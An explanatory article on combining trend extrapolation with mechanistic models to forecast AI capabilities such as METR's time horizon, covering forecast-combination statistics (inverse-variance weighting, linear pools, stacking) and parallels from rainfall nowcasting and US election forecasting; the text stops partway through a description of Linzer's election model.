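# Combining trend extrapolation with mechanistic models in forecasting AI capabilities

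## What are trend extrapolation and mechanistic models, and why combine them?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly use two methods. In trend extrapolation, they fit a curve to the past values of a quantity, such as a test score, and extend it without modelling what drives the rise. In mechanistic modelling, they assume certain causes, such as the computing power that companies buy and the research that makes AI more efficient, and use equations to calculate the outcome. The methods often disagree, so a forecaster who uses both has to decide how much weight to give each. Election forecasters face a similar decision when they combine polls with economic and historical data.

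### One question in two forms

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) and members of the public. Respondents forecast AI's ability to complete long software tasks with 80% success, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. They answered one question with a fixed date (what is the longest such task that any AI will complete by the end of 2026?) and one with a fixed threshold (when will AI complete eight-hour tasks?).

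These questions use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure measures the tasks' difficulty by how long they take skilled people, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

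A trend line answers both versions with the same small formula. If the time horizon today is H₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

and it reaches a threshold X after

t = d × log₂(X/H₀) months.

When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. If the horizon doubled every seven months from that date, it would reach about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in September 2027.

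| Source of the answer (medians for people) | Longest task by end of 2026 | Arrival of eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line, doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' forecast matched the trend line when the question fixed the date, but was more than two years later than the trend when it fixed the threshold. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so an arrival in 2030 implies a doubling time of well over two years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered each version of the question separately and never compared the two.

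Error also affects the two versions differently. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Restarting the same trend line from that result gives 6.7 hours for the end of 2026, almost twice the earlier answer, but moves the arrival of eight-hour tasks only from September 2027 to February 2027. On an exponential trend, a factor-of-two error in the level shifts the date by exactly one doubling time. This matters because METR's measurements have historically had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction.

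### An answer from causes

A mechanistic model needs the quantities that determine the time horizon. The most basic is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Meta trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on the same text with the same methods. The versions differ mainly in training compute, so comparing them nearly isolates its effect.

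Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If reaching that level took 600 units of training compute a year ago and takes 100 now, algorithms have become six times as efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of six times a year, though its estimates from three families of models ranged from no gain to fifty times.

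Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in early 2026, so effective compute was growing thirteenfold a year. The gain in efficiency depends on what counts as equally good performance, so a forecaster who measures performance on a different scale gets a different figure for effective compute.

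Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used these quantities to build a causal model of the time horizon. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute,

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. They also assume that A improves at a pace set by the compute that companies spend on experiments. Since 2019 both compute and the time horizon have grown at steady rates. Put together, these premises make the growth rate of the time horizon proportional to the growth rate of compute, so that if one halves, the other halves.

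The forecast then depends on future compute. Whitfill and his co-authors used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, four years later than on the trend line alone (2029). At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

How much the two methods' forecasts differ depends on lead time, meaning how far ahead a forecast looks. They give nearly the same answer for the end of 2026, because the slowdown is projected to start later. They also nearly agree on eight-hour tasks, which the trend line reaches in 2027. The choice of method makes a large difference only for thresholds that lie beyond 2028.

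### Stating a forecast and checking it

A point forecast is a single value, such as "September 2027", while a probability distribution assigns probabilities to many possible values. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AI able to take over all of a leading lab's coding would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A point forecast of "2032" would not show that this distribution extends much further after that date than before it.

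Fixed-date questions can have distributions too. The prediction market Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is one example. The index, ECI for short, comes from the research group Epoch AI, which joins 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. The method gives each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and expects the score

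score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that have taken several benchmarks tie the benchmarks together, much as players who have met the same opponents allow a ranking of people who never played each other. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score means nothing alone, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

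In March 2026 traders on Manifold gave 29% to a top score between 170 and 175 at the end of the year, and 33% to anything higher. Because a record can only rise, that 33% is also the probability that a model scoring 175 will arrive before 2027. In general,

P(record at date t is at least X) = P(X arrives by date t).

So a full distribution for every date also answers every "when" question. But people don't reason this consistently. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' answers shifted greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it had a given probability.

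A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and AI forecasting has few. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's new estimate of progress at Anthropic. Events given a 4% chance should happen about one time in twenty-five even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. One such surprise is a reason to re-examine a model, as Lifland and colleagues did, but it cannot establish that the model's probabilities were wrong.

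Forecasters can also check a method by backtesting it, which means making a forecast from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to capability scores up to September 2024 and found that its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a hard date, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mechanistic models are harder to backtest. METR's simple model centres on AI automating AI research, and very little of that happened before 2025, so METR considers a backtest probably infeasible.

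### What each method lacks

Trend extrapolation requires only a series of measurements, a type of curve, and the assumption that growth will continue as before. It cannot predict when growth will change. Fitting a curve that levels off does not solve this problem, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR warns that with data from that part alone, small differences in the measurements lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Evidence about a coming change in growth has to come from outside the series. The AI Futures Project names limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting as possible causes of a slowdown, and AI's growing role in AI research as a possible cause of acceleration.

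A mechanistic model can turn such causes into dates, but any weakness in its equations affects those dates. Whitfill and his co-authors leave research labour out of their main model. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without additional compute. METR's simple model includes labour. Once AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, and the labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so it doubles at f = 0.5. Automation therefore speeds up research only in METR's model. A forecaster in 2025 could not have used data on past time horizons to choose between the two equations, however much they had.

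The models' parameters are also uncertain. METR's model has eight, which METR describes as "basically educated guesses". The AI Futures Model, from which METR simplified it, has 33. One of them governs whether each successive doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, varying that parameter alone across plausible values moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050.

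In practice the methods overlap. A mechanistic model usually extrapolates its inputs, as Whitfill et al. do with computing power per dollar. The original AI Futures Model went further and used METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute automated coding would require. An error in that trend would distort both the extrapolation and the model's forecast, which weakens the case for treating them as independent.

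Still, the two methods fail for different reasons, which gives a forecaster reason to use both. A trend line fails when the drivers of the trend change, and a mechanistic model fails when the modeler has misunderstood the drivers or misjudged their strength. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, recommends stating each forecast as a distribution and mixing them. In its example, one method puts the next major breakthrough three to four years away and another puts it one and a half to two years away. The mixture gives two to three years, with a wider range than either. Each forecast's share of the mixture is its weight, and election forecasting offers a precedent for setting the weights.

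### The parallel with elections

Election forecasters use polls, which record how people say they would vote now, and fundamentals, which are structural predictors such as economic growth, incumbency and past votes. Months before an election, opinion can still change, so forecasters rely more on fundamentals. They shift weight to the polls as election day approaches. The obvious analogy for AI treats trend extrapolation like polls and mechanistic models like fundamentals, giving the trend more weight as the forecast's lead time shrinks.

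Polls, however, measure the current level of what is being forecast. If 52% of voters back a candidate today, 52% is already a usable forecast of the result, with no assumption about growth. A time horizon of three hours in May has to be projected along a slope to give a sensible forecast for December, and any error in the slope compounds with lead time. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time of the time horizon may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Starting from the same measurement, forecasts based on those two doubling times differ by a factor of 1.8 after eight months and about 35 after four years.

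Elections also have fixed dates, so the forecaster always knows how many days remain and can set the weights by the calendar. This doesn't work for forecasting the year in which AI will be able to do a month's work, because the lead time is what the forecaster is trying to estimate.

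## How can two forecasts of the same thing be combined?

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average them. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1906 visited a competition to guess an ox's weight. The average of 787 guesses was very close to the true figure. If one forecast has been more accurate than the other, a forecaster can give it more weight. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, used past errors to weight two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

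### Weighting by accuracy

Suppose a trend line predicts that some AI milestone will arrive in 2028, and a mechanistic model predicts 2034. Suppose also that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors would average zero over many uses. The trend's errors have a standard deviation (SD), or typical size, of s₁ = 1 year, and the model's have an SD of s₂ = 2 years. The variance is the square of the SD, so the variances are 1 and 4.

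If the trend gets weight w and the model gets 1 − w, and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined forecast's error is

V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂².

To find the lowest point of this curve, set its slope, 2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂², to zero. The best weight on the trend is then

w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²).

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, because each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. Here the trend's weight is 4/5 = 0.8, and the combined date is 0.8 × 2028 + 0.2 × 2034 = 2029.2. The combined SD is 0.9 years, slightly smaller than the trend's. The less accurate forecast still helps, because its errors sometimes cancel the trend's.

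### When the errors are correlated

Independent errors are rare. Forecasters tend to use overlapping data and similar methods, so, as Wang and colleagues note, their errors are often highly correlated. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the variance gains a term:

V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁s₂.

Minimising it in the same way gives the weight that Bates and Granger derived:

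w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂).

With the same two forecasts, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Weight on the trend | Combined date | Combined SD (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 2029.7 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 2029.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 2028.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2028.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 2026.0 | 0.89 |

Combining the two forecasts helps less as the correlation between their errors rises from −0.5 to 0.5, because errors that move together cancel less. At 0.5 the mechanistic model adds nothing. When the trend is one year late, the model is on average also one year late, so the gap between them does not help estimate the trend's error.

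When the correlation is above 0.5, the trend's weight exceeds 1 and the model's becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.8, when the trend's date is one year too late, the model's is on average 1.6 years too late. A model date well after the trend's date therefore suggests that both are too late, and the best estimate is earlier than either. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that in general both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller SD divided by the larger.

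The algebra is correct, but using it with a rough estimate of r is risky. In this example, raising the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9 would move the combined date from late 2026 to mid-2024. In a 2009 paper that Claeskens and colleagues discuss, Smith and Wallis advise forecasters who estimate weights to ignore the correlations and use inverse-variance weights.

### Multiplying distributions or mixing them

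The same weights can lead to very different probabilities, depending on how the forecaster combines the full distributions. One method is to multiply the two probability densities at every possible date, then rescale the results so that they total 100%. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), so is the product, and *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity* (2010) proves that its mean and variance are those of inverse-variance weighting. Multiplying therefore gives 2029.2 with an SD of 0.9 years. This method is a Bayesian update, in which the forecaster starts with one distribution and revises it using independent evidence summarised by the other.

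A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities themselves. If one forecast gives a 2% chance of arrival by some date and the other gives 60%, an equal pool gives 31%. For weights w₁ and w₂ and means m₁ and m₂, the pool has

mean M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂

and

variance = w₁s₁² + w₂s₂² + w₁(m₁ − M)² + w₂(m₂ − M)².

The last two terms measure the disagreement between the forecasts. In an equal pool of the example's forecasts, the average variance is 2.5 and the disagreement adds 9, so the SD is √11.5, or about 3.4 years. The distribution has peaks around 2028 and 2034, and its mean, 2031, is in the valley between them, where the density is about a sixth of its value at the 2028 peak.

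| Method | Mean | SD (years) | Chance of arrival after 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 2029.2 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Linear pool, 80% on the trend | 2029.2 | 2.7 | 17% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2031 | 3.4 | 42% |
| Averaging quantiles, equal weights | 2031 | 1.5 | 25% |

To average quantiles, a forecaster takes the date by which each forecast reaches, say, a 10% probability, averages those dates, and repeats this for every other percentage. The resulting distribution has a single peak. The combined forecast depends on the method as well as the weights. In the table, a pool with 80% of the weight on the trend has the same mean as the product, but gives more than a hundred times the probability to a date after 2032.

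Multiplication is right when the forecasts draw on separate evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe a panel of climate experts who all assign a probability of 90% to the same event. If each expert started from a much lower probability and moved to 90% because of different private evidence, the panel has more evidence than any member, and its probability should exceed 90%. If two experts began at 50%, each now has odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying these gives 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, whereas averaging their probabilities gives only 90%.

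The experts' shared starting point must count only once. If both had begun at 90% and learned nothing new, multiplying their odds would give 81 to 1, with no evidence for the increase. Dividing by the shared starting odds of 9 to 1 brings the result back to 9 to 1. Correlated evidence causes similar double counting, and Dietrich and List show that the case for simple multiplication then fails. For example, the original AI Futures Model already uses METR's time-horizon trend, so multiplying its forecast by one from that trend would count the same measurements twice.

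Another problem with multiplying in this example is that the product is as narrow as it would be if the two forecasts agreed perfectly. If both forecasts were unbiased and independent, with the stated SDs, the gap between them would have an SD of √5, or 2.2 years, and a gap of six years or more would occur less than 1% of the time. When forecasts disagree by this much, the more likely explanation is that at least one has a wrong assumption or too narrow a distribution.

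A linear pool suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two models is right but does not know which. Suppose the forecaster sees a 50% chance that past growth will continue, in which case the trend's distribution is right, and a 50% chance that the causes in the mechanistic model will determine growth instead. The laws of probability then require giving the two distributions equal weight. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure for a group but not as a way of combining the group's evidence. Their objection is weaker here because the weights are the forecaster's own probabilities that each model is right.

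Wang and colleagues report that combining well-calibrated forecasts can produce a poorly calibrated one, because disagreement among the forecasts makes the combination too wide. When the individual forecasts are overconfident, this widening can help, though it may not be enough if they share the same mistake and hardly disagree.

### Learning the weights by stacking

Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool that weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right, given the observed data. The forecaster gives each model a prior probability, then raises or lowers it according to how probable the model made those data.

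Weighting models by their posterior probability works well if one of them is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) argue in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that it is flawed when none of them is true, because as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the single model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better. The weights can also depend on arbitrary choices. In their example, a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening a vague prior for it from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes the model's predictions, but divides the model's posterior probability by about ten.

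They recommend stacking, which the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight also used. Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts data that the models were not fitted to:

1. Leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability (or density) that the model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights, none negative and all adding to 1, that maximise the average logarithm of the pooled probabilities.

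In symbols, stacking maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ),

where p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i after fitting all the others. The logarithm heavily penalises a combination that gave almost no chance to something that then happened.

Bayesian model averaging and stacking can give the same models different weights. Suppose an event happens in 60% of quarters, model A always gives it an 80% chance, and model B always gives it 20%. After ten quarters with six events, Bayesian model averaging with equal priors puts 94% of the weight on A. After 100 quarters with 60 events, it puts almost all the weight on A, and its forecast stays close to 80% from then on. Stacking puts two-thirds of the weight on A in both cases, because ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%, the observed frequency.

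Stacking can only find the best mixture of the models it is given. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018), a response to the paper by Yao and colleagues, repeats their acknowledgment that the real process may not be a mixture of those models. If the real process adds an effect from one model to an effect from another, no set of weights will reproduce it. Yao and colleagues would prefer to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, and they treat stacking as the practical alternative.

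If a forecaster leaves out a quarter from the middle of a time series, the models can use later quarters to predict it, which is impossible in real forecasting. Wang and colleagues instead recommend a series of backtests, each starting from a later date than the one before.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Weighting forecasts by past performance often works worse than taking a simple average, though in principle it should do at least as well. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name Stock and Watson coined in 2004. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 time series.

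Much of the explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the weights. In the two-forecast case, a weight w that differs from the best weight w\* raises the variance by

(w − w\*)² × D,

where D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w\*)² × D. An estimated weight may be correct on average, but it varies with the data that happen to be available. Claeskens and colleagues show that when this variation is independent of the forecasts, it adds the variance of the estimated weight times D. Comparing the two costs gives a simple rule: estimating the weight pays only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

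For the forecasts with SDs of one and two years and independent errors, the best weight is 0.8, so an estimated weight beats equal weights if its standard error is below 0.3. Two methods often differ less in accuracy than these do. With SDs of 1 and 1.2 years, the best weight is 0.59 and the standard error has to be below 0.09, which takes about 30 independent past errors from each method. Estimated weights usually do worse than this calculation implies, because forecasters tend to estimate the weights and the forecasts from the same data. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if both original forecasts are unbiased.

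Other researchers think the weights themselves are less to blame. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes the puzzle to the way forecasters usually produce combinations. Statistical tests comparing combinations produced this way have little power to detect a real improvement, which favours the simple average. More efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) returns to Bates and Granger's airline example and corrects for serial dependence, the tendency of one period's error to resemble the previous period's. Optimal-weight combinations that had performed poorly became competitive after this correction.

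These results show that estimated weights can work, but estimating them still requires a track record. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average, or weights that ignore correlations, when historical data are limited. They also favour the simple average when the process may have changed, since weights learned before a change may be wrong after it. A compromise is to start with weights chosen by judgement and adjust them gradually to fit the data. Bayesian methods do this formally, giving the data more influence as the record grows.

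### Why the weights should depend on lead time

A method that is accurate one year ahead may be poor ten years ahead, so giving it the same weight at every date is usually wrong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how quickly the errors of a trend forecast should grow. The paper studies the cost of technologies, but the reasoning applies to any quantity that grows or shrinks by a roughly steady percentage.

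Let y be the logarithm of the quantity. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with variance K². Because every shock permanently shifts the level, y follows a random walk with drift. The forecaster estimates μ from the past m yearly changes and extends the line from the latest value. After τ years the error is

τ × (error in the estimated slope) + (sum of τ new shocks).

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the shocks contribute K²τ. The slope estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the slope's error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The total is

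K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Variance from the shocks grows in proportion to lead time, and variance from the uncertain slope grows with its square. The slope becomes the larger problem once the forecast looks further ahead than the number of years used to estimate it. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction because K is also an estimate.)

The next table shows the results of inverse-variance weighting for two forecasts with independent errors. One is a trend fitted to five years of changes, with K² = 1. The other is a hypothetical mechanistic forecast whose error variance is 10 at every lead time.

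| Lead time (years) | Variance of the trend forecast | Weight on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.09 |

A real mechanistic model's errors would also grow with lead time. The weights depend on the ratio between the two variances, so they would stay the same if both variances grew at the same rate. Shifting weight as lead time increases therefore requires evidence that one method's errors grow faster than the other's.

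To test their formula, Farmer and Lafond backtested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They fitted each trend to only five yearly changes and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. Once they allowed for shocks in one year carrying over into the next, the errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts. The forecasts did not model sudden changes in trend, but the measured errors include the effects of those that occurred in the data.

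Pooling the technologies was necessary because a single series provides few independent tests of long-range forecasts. A 20-year series contains only four non-overlapping five-year periods. A forecaster who wants a separate weight for each lead time will have the least evidence for setting the weights at the longest lead times, where the methods may differ most.

### Rainfall: measuring the weights directly

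Rain forecasters have far more data. To forecast rain over the next few hours, they can extrapolate recent radar images by moving the observed rain along its current path, a method called nowcasting. They can also run a numerical weather prediction model, which uses physical equations to calculate the future state of the atmosphere. Nowcasting resembles trend extrapolation, and the weather model is a mechanistic model.

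*Scale-dependent blending of ensemble rainfall nowcasts and numerical weather prediction* (Imhoff, De Cruz and colleagues, 2023) explains why neither radar nowcasts nor weather models are enough on their own. Radar can measure rain every five minutes on a grid of one-kilometre squares, and a nowcast starts from the latest radar observations. But a nowcast cannot predict where rain will form or die out, and it loses skill after about 30 minutes for small thunderstorms, two hours for larger systems, and six hours for rain on a continental scale. Weather models can represent these changes, but they often misplace intense rain in the first few hours. In Belgium and the Netherlands they run only every six hours, and the results take several hours to reach users.

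Bowler, Pierce and Seed (2006), in *STEPS*, introduced a system that blends the two according to their measured skill. Imhoff and colleagues built a successor in pysteps, an open-source forecasting library. It sets the weights in several steps:

1. Split the rain pattern into spatial scales, from broad bands of rain to small showers, because large features last longer.
2. At each scale, measure the correlation between the weather model's current forecast and the latest radar image.
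3. Project both methods' skill forward. The nowcast starts with a correlation of 1, which falls at a rate estimated from recent radar images. The weather model's correlation moves towards its average over recent days.
4. Calculate new weights for every scale and lead time, and give the remainder to random noise, which represents the part of the rain that neither method can predict.

In the original STEPS formula, each forecast has a ratio of explained to unexplained variance, λ = ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is its expected correlation with the actual rain. The nowcast's weight is

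w = ρ_nowcast × √( λ_nowcast / (λ_nowcast + λ_model) ),

and the weather model's weight has the same form. The squares of the three weights add up to 1, which keeps the blended pattern as variable as real rain.

If the nowcast's correlation is 0.9 and the weather model's is 0.6, the weights are 0.85 for the nowcast, 0.20 for the model and 0.49 for noise. If the nowcast's correlation later falls to 0.3 and the model's stays at 0.6, the weights become 0.12, 0.55 and 0.82. The weather model gets more weight because the nowcast has lost skill, and the larger noise term widens the range of possible outcomes.

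This formula assumes that the nowcast and the weather model are uncorrelated. In 2013, Seed and colleagues developed an alternative that accounts for the correlations. Its weights can be negative, as Bates and Granger's can. Rain forecasters can estimate those correlations more reliably than most other forecasters, because a radar that scans every five minutes produces 288 images a day.

Imhoff and colleagues tested their system on three heavy-rain events in Belgium and the Netherlands in 2021, including the July storms that caused catastrophic floods. In most comparisons the blend did as well as the nowcast or better, and it improved on the weather model for the first few hours. Its advantage over a simple linear blend shrank when they scored the total rain over a river catchment instead of the rate at each moment. Even with plentiful data, then, the gain from carefully measured weights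 depended on what the forecast was for.

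## Why do election forecasters move weight from fundamentals to polls?

American election forecasters also combine two methods whose accuracy changes with lead time. Because they see only one presidential result every four years, they cannot measure each method's skill as they go, as rain forecasters do. So they base their weights on a theory of how voters make up their minds, which began as an attempt to solve a puzzle about polls.

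*Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable* (Gelman and King, 1993) notes that political scientists can predict the popular vote to within a few percentage points months before a presidential election, yet polls vary wildly during the campaign. *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, also by Gelman and King, gives two examples. In 1988 the Democrat Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush by 17 points at one stage and lost by 8. In 1984 Walter Mondale led by 4 points at one stage and lost in a landslide. If campaign events change so many minds, it is odd that they hardly change the result.

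Gelman and King analysed more than 67,000 individual responses from 49 commercial polls in 1988, and aggregate poll results from the campaigns of 1952 to 1992. They concluded that people who answer pollsters during a campaign are often poorly informed. For example, support for a candidate reliably jumps during the party's nominating convention, although almost everything about a convention is predictable. Voters learn where the candidates stand as the campaign goes on, and finally choose according to what Gelman and King call "enlightened preferences", which also reflect ideology and party loyalty. Gelman and King acknowledge that they can show this explanation fits the polls and the results, but cannot prove it.

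If they are right, an early poll measures opinion that will later move in a partly predictable direction. The forecaster Nate Silver took a different view in 2010, writing that in races with many polls, the safest assumption is usually that the polls are equally likely to move towards either candidate. Washington Monthly (2012) objected that fundamentals often indicate where polls will end up. Even when Dukakis was 10 points ahead, experts were fairly sure that Bush would win.

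### When polls become informative

Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien measured how the value of polls changes over a campaign. For Erikson and Wlezien, in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, the evidence was nearly 2,000 national polls covering all 15 presidential elections from 1952 to 2008. Many days had no poll, and random sampling error obscured the real movements within each campaign. They therefore compared different elections at the same lead time. For each number of days T before the election, they fitted a line across elections:

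vote = a_T + b_T × (poll share T days before) + error.

In *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson interpret the slope b_T as the proportion of a poll lead that typically survives until election day. If it is 0.8, a forecaster should expect a 10-point lead to shrink to 8 points. R² measures how closely the elections fit the line, from 0 if the polls do not help predict the vote to 1 if they predict it perfectly.

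The political scientist John Sides reports that in the campaigns from 1956 to 2008, R² was close to zero 300 days before the election (1968 is left out because it had no polls that early). It rose sharply over the next three months or so, as the primaries made the eventual nominees better known, and even more sharply in the final three months. By election day, the polls nearly matched the result.

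Polls taken in mid-April, about 200 days before the vote, pointed to the winner in 11 of the 15 elections, according to a summary of the book quoted by Political Wire (2012). This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because coin tosses would pick at least 11 winners about 6% of the time, and some of the 15 elections were landslides.

The timing of this shift also depends on the kind of election. *Political Parties and the Timeline of Elections* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2015) reports that British parliamentary polls begin to indicate the result years in advance. Across 45 countries, voters' preferences settle much later in presidential elections than in legislative ones. A forecaster who used the American timetable for a British election would therefore give early polls too little weight.

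### What a fundamentals model contains

Early in an American campaign, forecasters need something better than polls. One widely used fundamentals model is Alan Abramowitz's Time-for-Change model. It predicts the share of the major-party vote (votes for the Democrat or the Republican) that goes to the candidate of the president's party, using three variables:

- economic growth in the second quarter of the election year
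- the president's approval rating in June
- whether the president's party has held office for at least two terms.

In 2008, the model estimated a constant and a coefficient for each of its three variables from 15 past elections. It predicted 54.3% for Barack Obama, who received 53.7%. An earlier version, using first-quarter growth and the March approval rating, predicted 56.8%.

The Economist's 2020 fundamentals model was more elaborate. It used an index of eight economic measures, the president's approval rating, the share of swing voters in the electorate, and whether the incumbent was running (Morris 2020, *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*). The effect of economic growth depended on the last two, so a boom could matter less when few voters were willing to switch parties. Morris and his colleagues fitted the model to the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016. When they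 predicted each election from the other 17, the typical error was 2.6 percentage points. An error of that size in one candidate's share shifts the gap between the two candidates by 5.2 points, enough to change the winner of many elections.

*Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?* (Lauderdale and Linzer, 2015) argues that most fundamentals models claim too much certainty. These models generally ignore uncertainty in their coefficients, in the choice of variables, and in how the national vote translates into victory in the Electoral College, where most states give all their votes to the statewide winner. Using elections from 1952 to 2012, the paper estimates that a 95% interval should extend about 7 points either side of the predicted national vote and about 10 points either side of a predicted state vote.

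If errors are normally distributed, an interval of ±7 points implies an SD of about 3.6 points. A candidate with a fundamentals-based forecast of 54% then has a 13% chance of losing the popular vote. With an SD of 2.6 points, the chance would be 6%.

The forecasts for the 2008 election show how much the choice of model can matter. Two months before the election, one historical model gave Obama a 72% chance, another rated the race a toss-up, and a third gave his opponent, John McCain, an 83% chance. The forecasters worked from similar histories but chose different variables, and no model's probability included the uncertainty in that choice.

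### Fundamentals as a prior for election day

Those figures come from Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, which also proposed a way to correct a fundamentals forecast as polls arrive. Drew Linzer's model treats the fundamentals forecast as a Bayesian prior and works in five steps:

1. **Set a prior for election day.** The forecaster predicts each state's vote from fundamentals. For 2008, Linzer took the Democrat's 2004 share in every state, added the national gain that the Time-for-Change model predicted, and adjusted for the candidates' home states. The forecaster also chooses a precision, τ, which is higher for a more trusted prediction.
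2. **Link election day to earlier days.** Opinion follows a random walk, changing by a small random amount each day. Linzer runs the walk backwards from election day, because fundamentals help predict where opinion will finish but not how it will get there.
3. **Separate state and national movements.** Opinion in a state on a given day is the sum of a state component and a national component, which moves every state in the same direction. The national component must reach zero on election day. Polls in one state can therefore improve the estimate for another that has few polls.
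4. **Add the polls.** Each poll is a noisy measurement of opinion in one state on one day. The model estimates the whole path of opinion that best fits the polls and the prior together, including the days still to come.
5. **Simulate the result.** The model draws many possible outcomes for all the states and counts how often each candidate wins a majority of the electoral votes.

In symbols, if β is a state's component on Linzer's scale and J is election day, the first two steps are

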